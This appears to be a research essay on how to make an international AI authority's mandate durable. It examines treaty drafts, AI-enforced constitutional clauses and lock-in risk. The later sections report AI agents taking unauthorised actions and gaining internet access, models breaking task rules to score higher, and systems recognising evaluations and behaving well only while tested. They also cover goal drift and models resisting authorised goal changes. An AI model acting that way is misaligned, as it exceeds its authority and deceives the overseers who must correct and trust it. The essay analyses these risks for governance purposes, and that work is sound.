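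International law has no single equivalent of a constitutional court. The ICJ can hear a dispute between states only if they have consented, and its advisory opinions are not binding. After the *Certain Expenses* opinion, the Soviet Union and France still refused to pay for peacekeeping. Under the Charter, a member that falls two years behind on its contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, but when the Soviet Union fell that far behind, the Assembly spent most of its 1964 session avoiding votes so as not to apply the rule. In 1965 the United States stopped insisting that the rule be applied.

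Founders can give a tribunal binding powers, but they can't easily force members to keep it running. The World Trade Organization's appeals court had such powers, but appointing its judges required consensus, so a single member could block appointments. The United States did so because it thought the judges were exceeding their mandate. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case, even though the treaty was unchanged.

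International courts can sometimes act as a check on national constitutions. *External Review of Constitutional Amendments?* (2011) argues that human rights law could provide this check where national review fails, mainly in Europe. Germany amended the Basic Law in 2000 after the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the country's ban on women serving in armed units. Bosnia's constitution, part of the 1995 peace agreement, reserves the presidency for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that this discriminated against Roma and Jewish candidates, but fifteen years later Bosnian politicians still had not changed it. These courts are effective when governments have reasons to comply, and no equivalent court has authority over the members of a global organisation.

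An AI authority's permanence would depend largely on what members lose by leaving. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws must normally leave the whole treaty, so it can't reject the mandate and keep the benefits. If membership came with access to advanced chips, shared research and protection against a rival's secret projects, a government would have to give up all of these to escape the duty to prevent catastrophe. The pressure to stay would be strongest on countries that depend on others for chips and models, and weakest on the few that could build a catastrophic system alone.

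## What proposals for international AI bodies say about permanence

People who propose international AI agreements usually concentrate on what to prohibit. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) observes that they have paid little attention to how governments would later relax or end the restrictions. The argument that some protection has to last comes from a broader literature on threats to humanity's survival.

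### Protection without a gap

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* is about existential risks, which are risks of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ord wants humanity to reach "existential security", where these risks are low and stay low. They must stay low even after the present danger passes, because a small risk, repeated every century, eventually makes catastrophe almost certain.

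Ord would prefer the fewest binding international rules that could stop one or two countries from endangering everybody. He doesn't think this requires a world government, which might turn totalitarian or lock in bad values permanently. He suggests that a "constitution for humanity" might be enough if it made protecting the future paramount and provided the money and enforcement for it. That is close to a core mandate, but Ord doesn't work out who could amend it or how.

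He wrote more about institutions in *What kind of institution is needed for existential security* (2022), an essay for a United Nations report. In the reprint, *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, he argues that governments' commitment would have to be strong and lasting. He cites national constitutions as proof that institutional constraints can last for hundreds of years, though most constitutions don't last nearly that long. He also thinks a new global crisis could quickly make such an institution acceptable, as the Second World War did for the United Nations.

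Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been harmless or mixed, but someone may one day draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials.

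Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing great harm, no global body can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that somebody would use the technology destructively. The main remedies he discusses are much more effective preventive policing and much stronger global governance. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or that the remedies would be worth their dangers. He accepts that surveillance capable of stopping every bomb-maker would also be very useful to a despot.

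Nobody can uninvent a technology, so protection against a black ball would have to last until somebody found a defence. But neither Ord's argument nor Bostrom's shows that the same institution must provide it throughout. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year without an authority and 0.01% with one. The total risk over a century is about 1% if protection is unbroken, but about 10% if it lapses for ten years, with nearly all of that risk coming from the lapse. Two successive authorities that last fifty years each, with no gap between them, would give the same total risk as one that lasts a hundred.

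A note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives an example of governments replacing an institution while keeping its rules. The 1994 agreement that created the World Trade Organization kept the rules of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

The reasons for lasting protection therefore support a rule like the one on Antarctic mining, which keeps the ban in force until a replacement is ready. Members could close an AI authority that had become corrupt or useless once a replacement was ready. They could also evade the rule by replacing a working inspectorate with a committee that met once a year, so somebody would have to judge whether the replacement was adequate.

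### Perez's doubts about constitutions

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, agrees that AI safety needs commitments that last for generations, but he doubts that constitutions are the best way to make them. He argues in *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that entrenching a rule uses up scarce political capital and can't guarantee that nobody will change it later. He adds that constitutions, as national law, are poorly suited to a global problem and may also be unsuitable for digital risks such as those from AI.

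The examples of Portugal and Honduras support his point about later change. His objection to national law doesn't apply to an international charter, but he also argues that treaties produce long-term solutions to global risks less and less often because they depend on consent. He says little about why digital risks are different. One reason might be speed, since somebody can copy a dangerous model in minutes, while a court takes months to rule on it.

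Perez looks for commitments that work without a constitution. His first example is climate legislation in Britain and New Zealand, which set up independent bodies to advise the government and monitor its progress, with regular review by parliament. A government could weaken these bodies by cutting their budgets or refusing to appoint members, but Perez thinks this would do it serious political damage because the bodies are well respected. Even so, in October 2025 Britain's Conservative Party, which had supported the Climate Change Act in 2008, promised to repeal it.

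Perez also describes networks of private bodies that set standards, such as those companies use to report their carbon emissions. Companies can sign up to stricter targets than the law requires. The bodies cite one another and international treaties. He thinks this gives them authority and makes it harder for any of them to weaken its rules. He and a colleague mapped 472 citations among 41 such bodies and 92 treaty instruments. But a company determined to build a forbidden AI system needn't join.

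Perez suggests building a commitment into physical infrastructure. The mayor of Providence, Rhode Island, installed speed bumps, which a successor would find harder to undo than a lower speed limit. The city of Orange, Australia, planned a purpose-built music conservatorium, while New York under Michael Bloomberg adopted rules requiring schools to teach music. Perez thinks the building commits future politicians more firmly than the rules do.

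AI depends on large data centres, which makes it unusually well suited to technical enforcement of a charter. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty, proposes spreading a joint project's data centres across the founding countries and giving every founder's leadership access to a kill switch. If feasible, the project would also encrypt its models and split them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. These measures could stop a government that had decided to ignore the charter, which no clause can do by itself. But a government could also threaten to use its kill switch in an unrelated dispute.

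Perez adds that people should have to deliberate more carefully than usual before adopting a device that binds later generations, and should have to consider those generations' interests. He says the device should also include a way to release or break it. He thinks this matters most when software carries out a commitment automatically, because courts, parliaments and civil disobedience then have less effect.

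Members can end a written charter if they all agree, and any one of them can usually leave, but they may have no way out of an arrangement enforced by chips that stop working without a foreign licence. The more firmly founders bind their successors, the more carefully they need to plan how those successors can end or leave the arrangement.

### What the drafts make easy or hard to change

Few people have written an AI treaty. To help fill this gap, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offers a draft moratorium based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Two later drafts have opposite aims. The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Forethought's draft would have a group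 of countries build artificial general intelligence, and eventually superintelligence, together. Finke recommends terms for a treaty that limits computing power but doesn't draft a full one.

| Proposal | Duration | Technical limits | Changing the agreement | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Unlimited, with a review conference every three years | A technical body can change them, but the United States and China each have a veto | The United States and China must agree | 12 months' notice, and the country must give up or disable its large chip clusters |
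| Forethought | Interim, with definitive terms within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first | The organisation can change them | Two-thirds of votes, weighted by investment | No terms |
| Finke | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Members relax them when agreed conditions are met | Members must agree on the conditions for relaxing the limits | Four months' notice |

The numerical limits are the easiest part of MIRI's draft to change. The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The head of its technical body can change that threshold immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's first members are the United States and China, and either could undo a tighter limit by withholding approval.

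Keeping the old limit on training computation would gradually weaken the treaty. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, after three years a training run just under the limit could achieve what once took 27 times as much computation. The draft treaty also bans research into more efficient methods, partly to prevent this.

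Amending the main text takes only the agreement of the Executive Council. MIRI's team argues that requiring consensus protects the treaty from short-term pressure, while keeping the council small lets it respond quickly. But Article I, which bans superintelligence, has no more protection than any other article. The United States and China could repeal the ban together, even if a hundred other members objected. Other members may propose amendments and attend the review conferences, but the council doesn't have to follow their advice.

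As the NPT showed, members can still leave a treaty of "unlimited duration". The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles also had no expiry date, but the United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty.

MIRI's team intends the ban to end once the danger has passed. It suggests conditions for lifting the ban, such as a record of several years of solving AI safety problems, expert consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions appear in the team's explanation but not in the articles on amendment and duration. Article I bans superintelligence without qualification, while the preamble refers to preventing it "under present conditions". A government that wanted to build superintelligence could argue that conditions had changed, and a tribunal would have to decide how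 much weight to give the preamble.

Forethought's draft ties votes to investment. The United States holds 52% of the votes, the eight other founders share 15%, countries that comply with the rules share 10%, and later investors can buy the remaining 23%. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes, so the United States can block any amendment, and the nine founders together have just enough votes to pass one.

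The voting rule in the treaty text could also let the United States rewrite the treaty alone, despite the high threshold. Companies can buy up to 23% of the shares, but they get no votes. If they bought all 23%, and only shares with votes counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, which is enough to pass an amendment. Elsewhere in the note, major decisions also need the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which would prevent this. The treaty text omits that condition, probably by mistake, since the note is openly a work in progress.

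Neither MIRI's draft nor Forethought's makes its purpose harder to amend than the rest of its main text. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an easier procedure for administrative and technical changes than for amendments, and MIRI's team suggests that an AI agreement could do the same. That would make the technical details easier to change, but it wouldn't add any protection for the purpose.

The two drafts also show how hard it would be to agree on a permanent mandate, because MIRI's supporters would want the authority to prevent superintelligence, while Forethought's would want it to build superintelligence safely. Both drafts aim to prevent people from losing control of AI, so both camps might accept a clause limited to that aim. A broader clause would permanently commit the authority to one side of a question that experts still dispute.

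### The case for temporary institutions

Some people who are very concerned about AI risk think the first institutions should not be permanent. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill, a researcher at Forethought, argues that nobody knows enough about the best possible future to aim directly for it, and that locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anyone noticed them. He would rather establish a process for making decisions and leave the outcome open, as he thinks the American Constitutional Convention did in 1787. The convention is an awkward example because it also produced a clause protecting the slave trade.

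Another reason is that the founders may have no right to speak for everyone else. Forethought's nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Forethought concedes that this would be unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control. An interim agreement would at least give the excluded countries a date to ask for better terms.

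MacAskill also distrusts concentrated power. He thinks any single democracy might become authoritarian but several are unlikely to do so together, which is a good reason to prefer a coalition. Forethought's voting rule weakens this protection because the United States could make most decisions alone. If American democracy failed, the other founders would have to rely on their kill switches and the two-thirds rule for major decisions.

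Forethought's model is Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat began with interim agreements under which an American company managed the system and held most of the votes. Negotiators hoped to have permanent terms in force by 1970, but they finished in 1971 and the terms took effect in 1973. The interim agreements stayed in force until then. The permanent terms reduced the American share of votes and gradually ended the company's role as manager.

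The satellite precedent is encouraging, but the United States had reasons to share control, including its need for other countries' cooperation and markets. A government that controlled superintelligence might not need other countries at all. Forethought's draft allows up to five years after AGI arrives to settle the permanent terms, although the note suggests that being able to pause for only a few months could be hugely valuable once AI development accelerates. By the time the founders met to renegotiate, the strongest of them might have no reason to compromise.

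Finke's proposal is also temporary. During the first five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit on computing power. If members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke wants to wait before setting the conditions because nobody can yet specify when AI is safe enough, and because a few years under the limits would show how they affect safety research. He also thinks governments will want a plausible way out of the agreement because their views of AI change so quickly.

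He gives an example of how hard it is to write a good condition. Researchers offered testers incentives to make an AI system produce harmful answers. After 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened a challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If members had agreed to raise the limit once a system passed the first test, they would have raised it too early.

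Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long. Members would need to leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement started catching up. If no such country existed, he would not include a right to withdraw. MIRI's team wants twelve months because a departing country would have to dismantle its large chip clusters or hand them over under supervision. A government seems unlikely to do this just after deciding that its supreme interests were at stake, but MIRI's draft lets other members sabotage or bomb the departing country's data centres if it then tries to build superintelligence.

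Under Finke's plan, the agreement expires unless members extend it, so members who can't agree seem to end up with no agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor treaty in force. Finke also warns that AI companies expecting an agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand. Intelsat's rule, which kept the old terms in force until new ones replaced them, would suit a dangerous technology better. But it would also let any member that liked the old terms prolong them by refusing to agree to new ones.

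The case for temporary institutions is strongest when applied to particular methods of controlling AI. Finke points out that a limit on computing power needs conditions for relaxing it because computing power is only a proxy for danger. A ban on the dangerous capability itself, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without human help, might not need such conditions. He admits that nobody has a definition of such capabilities that developers couldn't get around. Still, founders who accept most of MacAskill's argument might let the proxies, the voting shares and even the organisation expire, and make permanent only a duty that describes the danger directly.

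### Where governments stood in late 2026

Governments have not yet agreed on anything that could contain such a clause. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Reuters reported that China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

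A few days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

MIRI's team imagines six stages leading to a full agreement and, eventually, to its end. In the second stage, American and Chinese officials set up secure lines of communication, and in the third they start negotiating limits on AI training. When the team published a conference version of its draft agreement in July 2026, it still thought the political will for the agreement did not exist.

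MIRI's team and Forethought both see value in having a plan ready in case politicians suddenly change their minds. If Ord is right that a crisis could cause such a change, governments might have only weeks to negotiate and would probably start from whatever drafts they had.

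## Clauses enforced by AI systems

An AI-enforced clause is a rule that AI systems apply and defend in place of courts and officials. So far, people have interpreted and enforced every unamendable clause. They retire, die or change their minds, and a government that dislikes their rulings can replace them, as Honduras's did. If engineers could build AI systems whose enforcement never changed, an AI authority's mandate might last far longer than any constitution has. Nobody knows yet whether they can. Whether they should is a separate question, because the clause itself could be a bad one.

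### Death and desertion

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), Will MacAskill describes death as a natural limit on entrenchment. Stalin died in 1953, and his successor denounced him three years later. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have trained an AI system to imitate him closely and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

It isn't clear how much death matters by itself. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. That suggests most dictators lose power in some other way first.

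Desertion may matter more. Many coups succeed because soldiers or security forces join them or decline to stop them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that a regime can hardly ensure that its human supporters stay loyal for ever, but could ensure this much more easily with AI supporters.

Thomas Dehler could only hope that civil servants would hesitate to obey an unlawful government. An AI official built to uphold a clause would refuse outright, but it would also keep enforcing the clause after every human official had concluded the clause was a mistake.

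### How a goal could stay the same

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years. One of the paper's examples is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is close to an AI authority's core mandate.

The institution first has to store the goal in enough detail. A written clause preserves the founders' words but not what they would have said about a new case, so Norwegians can still argue about the "spirit" of their 1814 constitution. An AI system could spend months questioning the founders about borderline cases, such as whether it would be a catastrophe if an AI took over one small country's power grid and ran it well. Officials could then store the entire system that questioned the founders and consult it a century later.

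Stored data can decay, and the simplest protection is to keep several copies and trust the majority. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of damage, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance that at least three fail is about 0.001%. The same method works for calculations if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. It works only if the failures are independent, so the copies have to be far enough apart that no single earthquake can destroy them all. Once they are, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could erase the AI system's goal.

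A working AI system changes even with perfect storage, because it has to learn about the world to be useful. People's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and experience alters them. If AI systems are similar, an AI inspector that spent ten years at the same company might gradually adopt the company's view of what is dangerous.

The proposed remedy is to reset systems often. Most would return regularly to a state that testers had examined thoroughly. Systems that needed long experience would have supervisors with less experience, who might not understand every decision but could block a disastrous one. For a hard question, the authority could start a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needed to know. It could also start several copies, give each the arguments in a different order, and have them compare conclusions. If the order changed the answer,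 something other than the founders' goal was probably determining the answer.

Some arguments might unsettle every copy of an AI system. An institution sufficiently concerned about this could keep its systems away from those arguments, or ban whole areas of philosophy and technology so that no unfamiliar questions came up. Finnveden and his co-authors include this option because it would work, but say they hope it would be rare.

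Finally, the institution has to survive its opponents. If AI systems did all the essential work, people could not bring it down by striking. A society with AGI might also be rich enough to assign an AI system to watch each person, since renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that much less surveillance would probably be enough, provided the institution kept control of highly destructive weapons and of travel into space.

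### What the argument takes for granted

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about storage and about defeating opponents solid. They are less sure that anyone can give AI systems the intended goals and stop those goals from drifting. They know of no credible objection that rules this out, but can't show that they have found every possible source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a completely stagnant society could achieve it. Leaving aside contact with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. None of these estimates predicts what people will actually build.

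Their biggest assumption is that somebody solves alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. They accept that nobody has, but think an easier version would be enough, for three reasons. The systems need only be about as capable as people. They can be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals. Finally, the systems' goals need only be close to what the founders wanted. For example, a system that guards against weapons of mass destruction can get some borderline cases wrong if it stops every flagrant one. This last reason favours a narrow mandate, since a system is more likely to recognise the loss of human control over AI than a breach of a vague duty to use AI wisely.

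Relying on AI systems to enforce an AI authority's mandate is partly circular. Governments would set up the authority largely because nobody knew how to align advanced AI, but the authority would need aligned AI to enforce its mandate. The circularity is only partial because the authority might align its own modest systems while reckless developers elsewhere built stronger ones, and because people could still misuse aligned systems. Even so, AI enforcement seems least available in the early years, when it would be most useful.

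*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI system capable of weighing reasons will treat rules imposed under threat of retraining as outside constraints, and will pretend to value them while looking for ways around them. If so, resetting it would only restore a system that had never accepted the mandate. The argument depends on advanced systems responding to pressure much as a resentful person would, which is also uncertain. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that people's changeable values probably helped their ancestors survive, and that developers who understood training well might avoid producing the same trait in AI.

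Even a loyal enforcer needs accurate information. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) proposes entrenched rules for the AI agents that manage buildings, on matters such as energy prices and comfortable temperatures. A separate computer model of the building would enforce them. Sensors drift and models contain mistakes, so a constitution that relies on a fallible verifier "inherits that fallibility". The verifier for an AI authority would have a further problem, because it would have to predict which new AI systems could escape control, and no theory exists for that comparable to the known physics of buildings.

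The most detailed argument that a clause could last forever also makes another large assumption, that a dominant institution has uncontested military and economic power. A real authority would not have such power, because its strongest members would have their own armies. Many people would also want the clause to prevent that kind of power.

### MacAskill's constitution and treaties

MacAskill turns the argument into a procedure for preserving a constitution. He first supposes that a single country, alliance or world government dominates everyone else. It would then:

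1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal;
2. give it the power to do so, either by letting it run the country or by building every military and police AI to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes;
3. store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, in several places;
4. reload the original from time to time to check that later systems, which learn and change, still have the same goal.

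He compares the fourth step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his summary of the paper, adds that the ghosts' views would be decisive. Much would therefore still depend on the founders, who may disagree. In 1791, two years after the new government began work, Madison argued that the constitution did not allow a national bank, and Hamilton disagreed. Anyone storing the founders' intentions would have to decide whose to store, or how to settle such disagreements.

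This procedure would make the usual kind of court capture much harder, because a new majority couldn't simply appoint friendlier judges. But it would create a reason to capture whoever trained the original AGI, since they could add their own preference, and whoever controlled the reloading, since they could substitute a different version. The safeguard against a tampered copy is to compare it with the others, but this fails if someone tampered with the original before it was copied.

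AI enforcement doesn't strictly require a dominant power. MacAskill thinks two countries could sign an AI-enforced treaty if each built its military and police systems to uphold it. Each would have to verify that the other had done so, which would require much better methods than today's for reading a system's goals from its weights. He expects some treaties of this kind, though not necessarily permanent ones, to appeal to both sides because they would avoid the losses of conflict. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly suggests that rivals could jointly design AI systems to embody a compromise and give them the means to enforce it.

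A treaty enforced by AI systems could constrain a state even after it withdrew. Finland could leave the ban on anti-personnel mines because its soldiers would lay mines once the law allowed it. If its army had relied on machines built to uphold the ban, the government could have given notice of withdrawal and still been unable to lay mines. The parties' right to end the treaty by consent would also hold in practice only if the machines' designers had included it, so an AI-enforced mandate could survive even a unanimous vote to repeal it.

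A reader of MacAskill's summary asked what would happen if several such institutions had conflicting values, and whether natural selection would favour the fittest. Research on this has barely begun. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) models a simplified economy of AI agents with different constitutions and uses evolutionary game theory to predict which ones will persist. Its premise is that aligning each agent separately may not be enough, because a compromised agent can recruit others. A treaty's enforcement systems might be recruited in the same way if they dealt every day with the systems of countries that hadn't signed it.

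### Do today's systems stay within their limits?

Evidence from 2026 can show how far developers are from guaranteeing that an AI system keeps to its authorised tasks. It can't refute a claim about what will eventually be possible, because no current system could run an institution for a century.

At present, there is no guarantee that an AI system enforcing a clause would stay within its mandate. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new version of Astra, its most capable model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was dissatisfied with how well the model did at "staying within scope and authorization". It released a later version in November. OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable models after one of them gained internet access it wasn't meant to have. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet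 After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Training resumed in October without internet access. OpenAI based this decision partly on "the current state of alignment research", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British evaluation in which agents built on both Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online.

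There is also evidence of progress. OpenAI reported in its September safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which tested whether models break a task's rules to get a higher score. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, over 25 scenarios, to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The comparison is second-hand and covers one kind of cheating, but such a wide gap suggests that developers have considerable influence over the behaviour. Even a 0.8% rate would be alarming in an enforcement system, because an authority inspecting the world's data centres would make a great many decisions.

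Testing raises a harder problem. The scheme of resets relies on testers to certify that a system is loyal, but a system that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that testers are at least as capable as the system they test, and so would notice any clue that gave the test away. Human testers may not meet that condition for much longer. The essay also accepts that some situations are too long or complex to simulate, and that a disloyal system could wait for one of those. It proposes supervising systems in unfamiliar situations and inspecting their internal computations, if researchers learn to interpret them well enough.

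*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment directly relevant to supervision. AI models managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while a stream of messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. The older GPT-4o-mini gradually shifted towards reducing emissions. Newer models kept to the profit goal for all 30 steps with hardly any deviation. In a further test, the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and could see its record. Several copied the drift, including two that had resisted it completely on their own. Only GPT-5.1 kept reliably to its assigned goal across the tests.

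The experiment shows that the briefing given to a freshly started system matters. A supervisor who learns about a ten-year-old inspection programme from the inspector's own files might adopt the inspector's bad habits along with the facts. Resets may still work, because the new system need not read the whole record. The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

### Lock-in escape velocity

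An argument by MacAskill gives reason to worry about a small permanent core even if engineers overcome all of these problems. Such a core looks fairly safe because it fixes one duty and leaves the rest open.

He calls it lock-in escape velocity. A world government secures its power for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, then uses those twenty to secure another forty. The numbers are illustrative, but a regime that followed this pattern could last a very long time without being certain of success at each stage. If each stage had a 90% chance of success, the government would have about a 35% chance of getting through ten of them, by which time it would have ruled for more than 10,000 years.

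The set of norms a regime entrenches can grow in the same way. *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that the world might begin by committing itself to a few minimal moral norms that "could inexorably lead to more thoroughgoing lock-in over time". MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, adds that this can happen without anyone having a grand plan at the start.

An AI authority could easily follow that path. To prevent catastrophe, it would need to know about every large data centre, so members would build a monitoring system. Since sabotage of that system could cause a catastrophe, members could reasonably let the enforcement AI protect itself. New kinds of AI might evade the monitoring, so the authority would restrict research into them. A campaign to close the authority might then look like a threat to the mandate. Each step would follow from the one before, and twenty years later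 the members might find they had made far more permanent than they intended.

It is unclear how likely a minimal norm is to expand by itself. MacAskill describes a way it could happen, but his historical examples are mostly of rulers crushing rivals, such as the medieval crusade against the Cathars. National constitutions offer mixed evidence. India's unamendable core has expanded since 1973 as judges found more in it, while Portugal's shrank when politicians lost patience with it. However, people enforced both, and the argument is about what happens when AI systems enforce the clauses instead.

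Some critics reject the view of history behind the argument. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), part of a series on MacAskill's earlier book, calls it contentious that society is malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that early flexibility tends to give way to rigidity. If the third claim is wrong, entrenchment might keep decaying as it always has. But AI enforcement is supposed to remove several causes of that decay, so past decay is weaker evidence that it will continue.

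A government far ahead of its rivals could also reach escape velocity with no charter at all. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, to leave one country or alliance far ahead of the rest, and thinks the leader would probably try to stay there. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from ever being locked in. A mandate that barred everyone, including the authority, from taking irreversible control could serve that purpose. The objection is much stronger against a mandate that exempts its enforcers.

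MacAskill also describes a benign version of the process. A country leading in AI might pause development for a month, learn that it needed longer, and extend the pause. It might convene a global constitutional convention that spent a month writing a temporary constitution, which would last a year until the next round of talks. A reader, Jacob Watts, replied that conventions covering ever longer periods would also lead gradually to lock-in. But he noted that a government clinging to power knows what it wants from the start, whereas people who are deliberating may change their minds. That is a reason to prefer renewable commitments, as long as renewal remains a real decision. For an AI authority, they have the drawback discussed earlier, that protection lapses if the members fail to agree in time.

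### Stable except for a vote

*AGI and Lock-in* partly answers the objection. An institution could be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. It could prevent revolutions, for example, but still let its population change the system by voting. AI systems would likewise defend the mandate against companies, hackers and rebellious generals, but accept changes that the members voted for by the prescribed procedure.

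This would keep much of the strength of AI enforcement while allowing mistakes to be corrected. The mandate would no longer be strictly unamendable, but it would be very hard to change except through the proper procedure. How well this works depends on details that are easy to overlook.

The AI systems would have to judge whether a vote was genuine. A system that accepted official results would have helped President Tandja of Niger, whose referendum the opposition boycotted. If it instead investigated whether the vote was fair, it would be acting as a constitutional court and, like a court, could find reasons to reject results that threatened its own position.

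AI systems enforcing a charter would also have to drop an old goal when an authorised change replaced it. In another test, Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, although a version of the same Claude model that reasons at length before acting usually switched. The researchers warn that agents which resist drift may also resist correction. A charter would need systems that could ignore many unauthorised attempts to change their goal and still accept a later authorised one, and designers could hardly test this under real conditions.

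Even an honest vote may come too late if nobody can disobey in the meantime. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that perfect enforcement by AI agents could end civil disobedience, obstruct legal reform, and give unprecedented power to whoever controls the agents. If AI systems had controlled the gates of Turkish universities, officials could not have quietly stopped enforcing the headscarf ban, and students would have had to wait for parliament and the Constitutional Court to agree. Oren Perez calls for release mechanisms because of this danger. Losing civil disobedience seems to do little harm when the mandate only bans building a catastrophic system, since very few people have a good reason to break that ban, but the harm grows quickly as the mandate expands.

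Moral reflection is harder to provide for than voting, because nobody has a reliable test to distinguish it from drift. A system that has changed its mind after ten years of experience may have learned something or gone wrong. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that resets remove both kinds of change. If the original system were started up in 2090, it would judge new evidence by its founders' standards. It might accept proof that a certain kind of AI was safe, but it would be much slower to accept that its founders had cared about the wrong things.

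*Living constitutions* (2026) addresses this problem on a smaller scale, in the written principles that developers train a single AI model to follow. It opens the operational rules to repeated public revision and treats commitments based on human rights and democratic values as relatively fixed, which leaves the public some way to revise those too. It warns that an overly rigid constitution ends up misrepresenting its society.

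AI enforcement would raise a moral problem that human courts do not. If the systems could suffer, the authority might harm them each time it wiped their memories or tested their loyalty under stress. *AGI and Lock-in* says that doing this to human minds would raise severe ethical problems, but that designers might be able to create AI systems that it would not harm. Founders would want to know whether these practices harmed their systems before relying on thousands of them.

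An AI authority wouldn't have to decide everything at the start. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution can become more stable gradually, as its technology improves and its members become more certain of what they want. The authority might begin with AI systems that only advised human inspectors, then let them halt a dangerous training run for a few days, and give them more power only if that went well. This is a sensible way to handle an unproven technology, but in MacAskill's account it is also how short-term entrenchment becomes permanent. Before each step, the members would therefore need to check that they could still vote to switch the systems off.

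## Drafting a charter with a permanent core and revisable powers

### Limits and duties

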